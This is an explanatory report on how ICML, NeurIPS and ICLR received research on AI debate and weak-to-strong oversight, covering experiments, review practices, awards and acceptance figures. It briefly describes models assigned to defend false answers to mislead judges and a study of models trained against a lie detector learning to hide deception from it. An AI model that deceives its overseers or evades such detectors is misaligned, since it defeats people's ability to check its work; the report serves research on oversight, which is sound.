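# How machine learning conferences received research on AI debate and weak-to-strong oversight

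## How oversight experiments and conference review work

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. One is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who knows less than either, picks one. Another is weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Research on both began in preprints and workshops and reached the main machine learning conferences in 2024, when *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These conferences select papers by peer review, and reviewers commonly expect a new method to beat a simpler one on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers can disagree about whether that expectation changed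 what the field studied.

### The oversight problem

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People write sample answers, or compare two answers from a model and mark the better one. This works as long as the person can tell which answer is better. When a question is beyond the rater's competence, the rater may reward an answer that only looks right. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

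Samuel Bowman, who works on the problem at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Doctors facing a new disease might ask a model to propose molecules for a drug. The model might know enough to do this better than any human, but its proposal would be little use if nobody could tell whether to trust it. Bowman said the problem also matters for safety, because many of the worst scenarios involve a model persuading people of something untrue.

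In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute to them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot steer a strangely built robot through a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. With harder tasks, they cannot recognise a good result without help because the flaws are too subtle. For these tasks, the researchers suggested letting a second AI system point out the flaw and the first one reply, until the exchange comes down to something a person can judge.

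### The debate proposal of 2018

Irving and colleagues described a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Developers would train the agents by self-play, the technique programs used to master Go by playing against copies of themselves. After training, an agent can answer the question without debating.

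Debate as an oversight method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI Safety via Debate" treats this as an empirical matter whose answer may vary by setting. It gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of each place. A debate follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, and if both sides play well, that line includes the point that decides the question.

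"AI safety via debate" supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P by computing H(q). If a model supplies a piece of evidence x for H to check, H can settle the questions in NP, where the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that there is some x that H accepts. With an opponent who replies y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, so Alice wins only if she has an opening that H accepts whatever the reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can settle every problem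 in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can help a weak judge. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many there are below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks a false part, and they continue until one number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about n rounds.

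The theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly, and the authors called the comparison only an analogy. They also worried that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that Bob may be unable to persuade a judge who already believes Alice's falsehood.

### Testing oversight before the systems exist

Such a scheme is hard to test directly because it is meant for systems that surpass every human at a task, and nobody can mark those systems' answers to check whether the judge was right. In 2018 most systems were also weaker than people. Irving and colleagues therefore substituted an advantage in information for one in ability, by letting the debaters see something that the judge could not. Later researchers call this information asymmetry.

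"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. An image counted as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the two figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. Much of the gain depended on a rule requiring the liar to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. Without the rule, the honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the six-pixel games and 59.7 per cent of the four-pixel ones.

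Once language models could argue in prose, researchers began using stories instead of pixels in their experiments. Most of the early ones used QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset of long texts with multiple-choice questions. According to Bowman, whose group built it, the stories take 20 to 45 minutes to read, and people who skim one for a minute cannot answer its questions reliably. The dataset includes an answer key, and researchers hide the known correct answer, called the ground truth, from the judge.

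An invented example shows what the experimenters vary. In a science-fiction story of about five thousand words, a cargo pilot named Oren turns back an hour before landing at a mining colony. The question is why he turns back. Answer A is that he has found out that the grain on board is infected. Answer B is that he has lost his nerve after an earlier crash. A is correct, but to see this a reader must connect a broken seal in the second scene with a remark about sick animals near the end. Oren's hands also shake at the controls, which makes B look plausible.

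A naive judge gets the question and the two answers, with no help from the stronger model. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average. A score well above that would suggest that the wording reveals the correct answer or, if the judge is a language model, that it was trained on the stories.

In consultancy, one model that has read the story argues for an answer the researchers assign it, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. The researchers run each question twice, once with the consultant defending each answer, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent. If the consultant has to defend B, it quotes the line about the shaking hands and describes the crash. The judge could ask whether anything was wrong with the cargo, but only after thinking of that possibility unprompted.

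In debate, a second model argues for A at the same time. It quotes the passages about the broken seal and the sick animals, and adds that Oren flew two routine trips after the crash. The judge gets this evidence without having to know what to ask. Debate is of little use if a debater can invent the evidence. Quotations from the story guard against this, as the pixels do in the MNIST game. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software compared each quotation with the story and marked those that matched.

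The last judge, the expert judge, reads the whole story. This judge's score is a rough estimate of the highest possible accuracy. It can be below 100 per cent because readers make mistakes even with the text in front of them.

Researchers compare the four conditions by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. The naive judge and consultancy serve as baselines, simpler methods that a new method must beat. Consultancy is the more demanding baseline because a consultant, like the debaters, supplies quotations. A judge who hears a debate might do better than a naive judge merely from having seen some quotations, so a gap between debate and consultancy is better evidence of the value of an opponent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a score that researchers agree to use for comparing methods, as many did with QuALITY.

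Researchers who use this stand-in acknowledge its limits. Bowman noted that if a debate on QuALITY runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can ignore the arguments and read it. Experimenters also choose how much more the debaters know than the judge. In an early experiment, Parrish and colleagues let judges look at the story for a short time, whereas later teams hid it completely. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists this difference among the possible reasons for their conflicting results. The most serious limit is that hiding the text makes the debaters better informed than the judge but not better at reasoning. "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Irving asked in Quanta Magazine. Khan and colleagues likewise wrote that access to information is only one way future models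 may surpass their supervisors.

Multi-agent debate is a different technique with a similar name. Copies of a model discuss a question to improve their answer, and there is no weaker judge.

Weak-to-strong training relies on labels rather than arguments. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly. Researchers train a larger model on those labels and score it against the correct ones. The larger model may copy the mistakes, or it may use what it learned in earlier training to outperform the small model, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers also train the larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling. They then report the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling the larger model closes when trained on the weak labels.

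### How the conferences choose papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. The three most relevant to this report are ICML, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) explains that these conferences review full-length papers and that accepted papers usually do not go on to a journal.

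Authors submit through OpenReview, a website that also holds the reviews. Reviewers indicate which submissions they would like to read, and the organisers assign them papers with the authors' names removed. The reviewers are researchers themselves and can be quite junior. For 2025, ICML asked reviewers to have the experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author, and it planned to give each of them about five submissions. A paper normally gets at least three reviews. Each contains a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors and scores.

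The authors then reply, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, considers the exchange and recommends a decision in a short meta-review. Senior area chairs check that their area chairs apply similar standards, and the program chairs decide the final list of accepted papers. For ICML's 2024 conference, submissions were due by February 1, reviewing ran from February 16 to March 14, a week for author replies opened on March 21, and decisions were announced on May 2.

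Some conferences give authors more freedom than others to act on criticism. ICML did not let authors upload a revised paper during the 2024 review, though they could make changes after acceptance. NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, lets authors report new results in a reply but tells reviewers to base their recommendation on the original submission. ICLR lets authors upload a new version while the discussion is open, and for the 2027 conference, software marks what changed from the original. Outsiders are therefore most likely to be able to tell at ICLR whether a reviewer's request led to an extra experiment.

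Conferences rank accepted papers as posters, spotlights or orals. Most are posters, which authors present standing beside a printed sheet. Fewer are spotlights, which the organisers single out for attention, and the fewest are orals, which come with a talk. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* counts 9,653 submissions and 2,944 acceptances, of which 2,609 were posters, 191 spotlights and 144 orals. Its *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 1,807 posters, 367 spotlights and 86 orals. An oral at either conference put a paper in the top one or two per cent of submissions. Conferences also give best paper awards.

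Workshops are smaller meetings on a single topic, held alongside the main conference with lighter review. Many publish no proceedings, and all three conferences let authors submit a paper that has already appeared at such a workshop. NeurIPS says in its 2026 reviewing guidelines that workshop papers may contain unfinished or only partly supported ideas, but that even the most speculative paper in the main programme needs strong support for its claims.

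A preprint is a paper that its authors put online, usually on the website arXiv, without peer review. The three conferences permit preprints and tell reviewers not to search for them, but the conferences differ on whether a preprint counts as prior work. ICLR told its 2026 reviewers that authors need not compare their work with papers that exist only on arXiv. NeurIPS treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when deciding what counts as prior work. The difference matters for research on debate, which was first proposed in a preprint.

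### Missing baselines and narrow benchmarks

A reviewer who complains of a missing baseline usually means that the paper omits a simpler or established method that a sceptic would try first, so readers cannot tell whether the new method produced the result. A debate paper that reported only the naive judge as a baseline would invite this complaint, because a single consultant might have helped the judge as much as debate did. In its handbook, NeurIPS gives a missing "critical baseline" as an example of a core problem that authors must answer, along with an incorrect proof that invalidates the main theorem. It tells area chairs to steer authors away from "unreasonable requests for additional experiments", but lets the chairs decide which requests are unreasonable.

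A narrow benchmark covers too little to support a general claim. A method that works on science-fiction stories might fail on mathematics or medical questions. Reviewers often express this concern by asking for more datasets. In one of the sample reviews that ICLR gives its reviewers, the reviewer of a reinforcement learning paper asks for a comparison shown in one domain to be extended to several. ICML's 2024 review form gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to hesitate over a technically solid paper. This guidance is general and does not show what any reviewer asked of an oversight paper.

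### Which reviews the public can read

For that, one needs the reviews themselves, and the conferences differ in what they release.

| Conference | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Official pages conflict | Official pages conflict |
| ICML 2025 and 2026 | Reviews public | Public only if the authors agree |
| NeurIPS 2024 and 2026 | Reviews public | Public only if the authors agree |
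| ICLR 2027 | Reviews public before the decision | Reviews public before the decision |

ICLR has the most open review system. For its 2027 conference, it scheduled the reviews to be released on October 29, 2026, six weeks before the decisions. It keeps the reviews of rejected papers online and refers authors to discussions from earlier years. At NeurIPS and, since 2025, at ICML, the public record consists mainly of accepted papers. If reviewers there rejected an oversight paper for lacking a benchmark, outsiders would learn of it only if the authors chose to publish the reviews.

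Sources conflict on whether ICML published its reviews in 2024, the year Khan and colleagues' debate paper won its award. ICML told reviewers that year that reviews of accepted papers would become public. But in 2025 it described publishing reviews as "new this year", and *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* also reports that ICML kept reviews closed until 2025. Since the two later accounts agree, the 2024 reviews probably stayed private. If so, outsiders cannot check what the reviewers asked Khan and colleagues to add or change.

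## How debate and weak-to-strong papers reached the main conferences

Research on AI debate took six years to reach ICML's main programme. In the meantime, most of it came out as preprints, forum posts and workshop papers. The paper that named weak-to-strong generalization appeared at the same conference.

### Preprints and a language conference, 2018 to 2020

Irving and colleagues put "AI Safety via Debate" online in May 2018. They wanted debates in ordinary language, but dialogue systems were then far from human performance. Apart from the MNIST test, they left their proposed experiments to later researchers. They also discussed how debate might combine with iterated amplification, which Christiano and two others set out in a preprint the same year. In iterated amplification, when a problem is too hard for a person to judge, developers combine solutions to easier parts of it to build a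 training signal. The first tests of the method used algorithmic tasks.

Both papers probably remained preprints. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still cites them as preprints eight years later. This is weak evidence, because authors do not always update their reference lists. For example, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites another theory paper as a 2023 preprint, although ICML published it in 2024.

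Some of the follow-up work appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss ideas. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano posted their progress on debate there in 2020, and *Debate is efficient with your time* cites their post alongside formal papers.

One related paper reached a main conference early, though in natural language processing. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) trained programs to argue for an assigned answer by choosing the sentences from a text that would most convince a question-answering model that saw no other part of the text. The chosen sentences also swayed other models and people, and people could answer questions correctly after seeing only about 20 per cent of the text.

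The team presented this work in Hong Kong in November 2019 at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Later debate experiments rely on the same information asymmetry, but in the abstract the team describes the work as a way to improve question answering and does not mention debate. Ethan Perez, the first author, went on to co-author one of the human-judge studies described next and the debate paper that won the ICML award.

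### Two negative results at workshops in 2022

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University then tested debate on human judges, using stories from QuALITY. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write the arguments because they hoped to collect examples that could later teach models to argue.

The researchers hired 14 experienced freelance writers. For each question, they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, which either at least three of five people had chosen under a time limit or most people who had read the whole story had called the best distractor. A writer received one of the two answers and defended it in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and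 50 cents for an incorrect one, since a false answer is harder to defend. The researchers released 2,944 of these arguments, covering 112 stories.

The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story while answering. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for each answer, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged every question in each condition, and no worker saw the same question twice. About a tenth of the tasks were easy questions to check that workers were paying attention.

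Workers were most accurate with quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with only the story. The researchers split the results by how they had chosen the wrong answer, which had met both tests in about half of the questions. On those questions, workers scored 68.0 per cent with only the story, 73.3 per cent with quotations added, and 71.7 per cent with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. Pointing workers to the right passage therefore seemed to help, but adding an argument based on it did not.

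Lack of time does not seem to explain this. The median worker who saw arguments answered after 57 seconds, and in a pilot, time limits of 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference. Mistrust may have played some part, though mistrustful workers were no less accurate than the others. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they had chosen to ignore them, in some cases after finding them too misleading.

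Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was a problem, because the two arguments on each question were independent and so neither exposed the other's flaws. They thought debate might need a second turn, and they cautioned that their study was not strong evidence against debate in general. They published the paper in the proceedings of a workshop on learning with natural language supervision, held in Dublin in May 2022.

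A few months later, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues followed with *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They reused the stories, questions and arguments from the earlier study and paid freelancers to write a rebuttal to each argument. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the better-performing half of 32 people after a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Each judge decided once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, judges also answered some questions after seeing only the story and the quotations.

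Judges could now abstain. At first the researchers set the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than 60 per cent sure. The judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75 per cent. The table gives the results of the second judgement, in per cent.

| Threshold for answering | Shown with the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
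|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent sure | Quotations | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| 60 per cent sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 75 per cent sure | Quotations | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 75 per cent sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Judges who saw a debate did slightly worse under both payment rules, but the differences were not statistically significant. Under the stricter rule, judges who gave an answer were right 83 per cent of the time with or without the debate. Weak writing is unlikely to explain these results, because two people rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals on a ten-point scale and the average was above seven. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

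Parrish and colleagues presented this study as a poster at the machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022. Neither paper records whether the researchers had first tried a main conference, and they may have considered a workshop the right place for a short study, so the choice of venue does not show that main conferences would not accept negative results on debate. Both experiments also differ in important ways from those that main conferences later accepted. In both, people wrote the arguments, the judges could look at the story, and there was no consultancy condition.

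In 2022 Bowman and colleagues released a preprint on how to measure progress in scalable oversight. The weak-to-strong researchers later grouped it with studies of people supervising existing models, which they thought did not address the core difficulties of supervising superhuman ones. In November 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues, including some researchers who had worked on the negative studies, released another preprint, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. This time human judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

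### ICML 2024

ICML met in Vienna from July 21 to 27, 2024. In an oral session called "Alignment", Khan and colleagues presented their finding that debate helped both human and model judges. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also gave an oral presentation of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which they reported that strong models trained on weaker models' labels consistently outperformed those weaker models.

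A third paper in the main programme, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), was theoretical. It redesigned the debate game so that an honest debater needs far less computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* still cites it as a preprint.

Experimental and theoretical work on debate in the 2018 sense reached the main programme in the same year. Searching the titles for "debate" would overstate the interest in oversight, because the conference also included a paper by the AI company InstaDeep (2024) on multi-agent debate, which is not an oversight method.

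Khan and colleagues' paper was one of ten to receive a best paper award during ICML 2024, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). It was the only one about supervising models that know more than their judges. Four of the others were about generating text, images, video or playable environments. The rest included a way to extract part of a commercial language model through its public interface, a theoretical study of memorisation, and two position papers, which argue for a view about the field. Burns and colleagues' paper was not among the ten.

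AIhub reprinted the winners' abstracts without any reasons from the award committee, and it is unclear whether the committee published any. The committee may have admired the comparison of debate with simpler methods, the experiments with human judges or the importance of the problem, but any of these explanations for the award is a guess.

In 2023, ICML had explained how it chose its outstanding papers. According to *Outstanding Paper Awards*, by Chen, Han and colleagues, the committee started from 32 papers that had high average review scores or a recommendation from a member of the programme committee. Its five members picked six winners for "excellent clarity, insight, creativity, and potential for lasting impact" and published a paragraph on each. If the 2024 committee worked in the same way, Khan and colleagues' paper must have had high scores or a recommendation, but that would not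 show what the reviewers liked about it.

### NeurIPS 2024 and later preprints

Five months later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues brought debate to the main programme of NeurIPS with a poster, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared debate with consultancy and with unaided judges on a wider range of tasks than earlier researchers had tried. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview* lists 3,648 posters, 326 spotlights and 61 orals, whereas ICML had 144 orals that year. Because orals were much rarer at NeurIPS, the difference in rank between their poster and the two ICML orals is a poor guide to how highly the reviewers thought of each paper.

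Researchers have continued to release debate papers as preprints. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras followed their ICML paper with another theoretical protocol in 2025. *Debate is efficient with your time*, also theoretical, appeared in February 2026. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* came out in September, written by researchers who worked with the Australian AI Safety Institute and had government funding.

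*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) appeared in October. The experimenters gave a language model two plans for a debater's speech. One fixed the evidence and conclusion, and the other set the style. This let them change how a debater argued without changing the facts.

A preprint from the autumn of 2026 may still be under review, so its status does not show that conferences have lost interest in debate. To count the debate papers accepted in 2025 and 2026 fairly, one would have to read the abstracts of accepted papers, because the titles do not distinguish oversight from multi-agent debate.

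### The awards of 2026

In 2026 both ICML and NeurIPS described how they chose their award winners. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, reported that the program chairs began with 53 papers, chosen by reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations. The chairs made sure each of the conference's eight subject areas had candidates, then cut the list to 22. Their criteria included a paper's likely longevity and its interest "beyond a niche subcommunity". Two members of an 11-researcher committee read each of the 22 papers without the authors' names, and the committee discussed every paper. The committee had no quota and chose two outstanding papers, both on diffusion models, and five honourable mentions.

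*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, received an honourable mention and was close to oversight. It studied what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Such training might make the model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The researchers used coding tasks on which models tend to cheat, and sorted the outcomes into open deception, internal activity that hides the deception from the detector, and answers that hide it. They found that a strong penalty for detected lies worked better when combined with a penalty for straying far from the original model.

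The award committee wrote that this gave "useful engineering foundations for scalable oversight". It also praised the combination of experiments with theoretical proofs, but complained that talk of a model's honesty could seem somewhat anthropomorphic. These comments are better evidence of what an ICML committee values in oversight research than anything known about the 2024 award, though they are about a different method and come from mostly different judges.

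ICML gave a separate award for position papers, which had had their own track since 2024. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, won the award. They argued that authorities can misuse the techniques that researchers develop to give AI systems good values. Area chairs nominated papers, and the track's two chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, separately read all the nominated papers and ranked them nearly the same.

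The chairs praised Ball and Hackemann for questioning the assumption that alignment researchers are "a force for good", for using real-world evidence and for proposing remedies. The chairs were looking for papers that raised neglected issues, gave clear evidence, treated other positions fairly and made practical calls to action. A paper could meet these criteria without beating a baseline. ICML was willing to honour a critique of alignment research, but judged it in a track with its own criteria.

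NeurIPS chose its best papers differently. NeurIPS (2026) reported that its program chairs considered about 85 papers from the main track, roughly 70 of which had qualified through high review scores and 15 through nominations by area chairs. The program chairs voted to reduce these to 14, and the area chair for each remaining paper argued for it in a series of calls. The program chairs then chose four best papers and two runners-up themselves. Two years earlier, the program and track chairs had nominated committees of outside researchers to conduct the search, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* (Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues, 2024).

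None of the six main-track winners in 2026 was about overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The closest one proposed a method for choosing which of an AI system's wildlife detections an ecologist should check by hand. The ecologist can recognise the animals but lacks the time to check every detection, which is an easier problem than the one debate is meant to solve.

At both conferences, most award candidates needed high reviewer scores or an area chair's support before any committee saw them. Ordinary reviewing therefore had some influence on the 2026 awards, though the published accounts do not include what the reviewers asked for.

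### The papers by venue

The table lists the papers by year. Those marked "preprint" first appeared as preprints, and some may have been published elsewhere since.

| Paper | Year | Venue | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | 2018 | Preprint | None |
| Iterated amplification | 2018 | Preprint | None |
| Perez and colleagues | 2019 | EMNLP | Main conference paper |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 2022 | Workshop in Dublin | Workshop paper |
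| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 2022 | Workshop at NeurIPS | Workshop poster |
| Bowman and colleagues | 2022 | Preprint | None |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 2023 | Preprint | None |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | ICML | Oral, best paper award |
| Burns and colleagues | 2024 | ICML | Oral |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | 2024 | ICML | Main conference paper |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | NeurIPS | Poster |
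| *Debate is efficient with your time* | 2026 | Preprint | None |
| *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* | 2026 | Preprint | None |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | 2026 | Preprint | None |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | 2026 | ICML | Honourable mention |
| Ball and Hackemann | 2026 | ICML, position papers | Outstanding position paper award |

### More papers in larger conferences

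Four of the papers in the table appeared in the main programmes of ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. The conferences may well have accepted more papers on debate and weak-to-strong oversight in later years, but they were growing so quickly that almost any subject would have gained papers.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 6,538 | 1,828 |
| ICML 2024 | 9,653 | Just over 2,600 |
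| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Not given | 7,896 |

The ICML submission counts for 2023 to 2025 and the acceptance count for 2023 come from Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics*. The other ICML figures come from the conference's own fact sheets. The two sources disagree for 2024, when ICML (2024) reported just over 2,600 accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 27.5 per cent, while Paper Copilot reported 2,944 and 30.5 per cent. Paper Copilot added spotlights and orals to a poster count that probably already included them. If it did include them, the official figure is correct.

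ICML 2025 accepted about a quarter more papers than the year before, and ICML 2026 accepted twice as many as ICML 2025. The acceptance rate stayed near 27 per cent throughout, so the growth came from more submissions. NeurIPS nearly doubled in size in two years.

The three papers by Khan et al., Burns et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. made up about one in 870 of the papers ICML accepted in 2024. This is only an illustration, because ICML may have accepted other oversight papers that year. To keep the same share in 2026, it would have had to accept seven or eight. Six would have been double the 2024 number but a smaller share.

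ICML's top awards became rarer as the conference grew. It named ten best papers in 2024, about one in 260 of those accepted, and two outstanding papers in 2026, about one in 3,300. With so few winners, the lack of a debate paper among them is only weak evidence that interest declined.

Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 272 papers at NeurIPS in 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. This was more than at ICML or ICLR, but it made up 3.4 per cent of the programme, the smallest share at any of the three conferences. Because number and share can diverge in this way, a claim that oversight research has gained ground since 2024 would need both figures for oversight papers in each year.

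## The view that benchmarks and baselines made oversight testable

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they had run only one small experiment. By the end of 2024, several teams had run debates about stories from the same dataset, reported judge accuracy and compared debate with consultancy. On one view, these shared measures turned debate from a proposal into a research programme. When a task has known answers, researchers can tell whether a method has failed, use a score to measure by how much, and compare it with a baseline to check whether any success is due to the method.

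This view combines arguments from several people, none of whom makes all of it. Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) argued that researchers who want to know whether debate works "should test it against a baseline", and described consultancy "as a way of measuring progress on debate". Burns and colleagues concluded from their weak-to-strong experiments that "it is feasible to make empirical progress today" on a basic part of aligning superhuman models. They also called good measurement "extremely important for making empirical progress in any field". Neither source credited conferences or reviewers, so the claim that conferences pushed researchers towards these measures is an inference that needs its own evidence.

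The negative results that Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 show how a fixed task can help even when a method fails. They had used a public dataset with an answer key, so the next team could use the same dataset and change what it suspected had gone wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues let debates run until the judge was ready to decide, let judges question the debaters, and stopped judges from reading the story the questions were about. This time, debate did better than the baseline. But the team made all these changes at once and also selected questions differently, so comparing the two studies does not show which change mattered.

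### Consultancy as a baseline

Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8 per cent of a story per round.

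The team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after it started collecting debates. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so judges could see the same amount of text in both formats.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to resemble a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings. A model trained this way may learn only to sound truthful, which a consultant told to defend a false answer does deliberately.

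The judges were always people, but the experts were either people or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The table gives judge accuracy in per cent.

| Experts | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 78 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). GPT-4's debates scored 78 per cent, 28 points above chance, and would have looked like a success if guessing had been the only baseline. But they did not differ significantly from GPT-4's consultancies, so adding a second debater had no clear benefit.

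GPT-4's weakness as a liar helps to explain this. Human consultants who defended a false answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4 did so only 13 per cent of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended a wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggested that judges can detect a badly told lie, but that an honest consultant never entirely removes their doubts.

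The researchers also read the sessions in which judges had chosen wrongly. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence. The team expected better debaters to reduce the problem in debates and better consultants to worsen the one in consultancies, which gave later researchers a prediction to test.

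Besides measuring accuracy, the team scored judges on how likely they thought each answer was. The score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who says 50 per cent at the start and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies. Judges of consultancies chose correctly 74 per cent of the time, but they would have scored higher on average by saying 50 per cent at the start and stopping. They tended to be overconfident, and the extra rounds lowered their scores.

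The comparison was flawed because the mix of participants changed over the months and consultancy started late, so the conditions did not run side by side throughout. The team checked its results with partial controls for these differences. The ten-point gap is a rough estimate because it is based on only 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies.

### How Khan and colleagues set up their debates

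Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story and the consultancy baseline but used language models as debaters. This let them run many more debates and vary the debaters' skill.

They chose QuALITY after finding that debate did not help on several other datasets. They kept only science-fiction questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and judged unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the annotators with a time limit had answered correctly. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that annotators considered the best distractor.

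Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote without seeing the other's new argument. The researchers instructed them to open with their case, then criticise the opponent's, then reply to criticism. Software labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, but the model judges at first gave invented quotations as much weight as real ones, so the researchers had to rewrite the judges' instructions.

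Model judges also tended to prefer longer arguments, so the team limited each debater to 150 words per round and each consultant to 300. Over three rounds, two debaters together or one consultant could write at most 900 words. Some model judges changed their decision when the answers swapped places, so the team had the models judge each transcript twice, once in each order.

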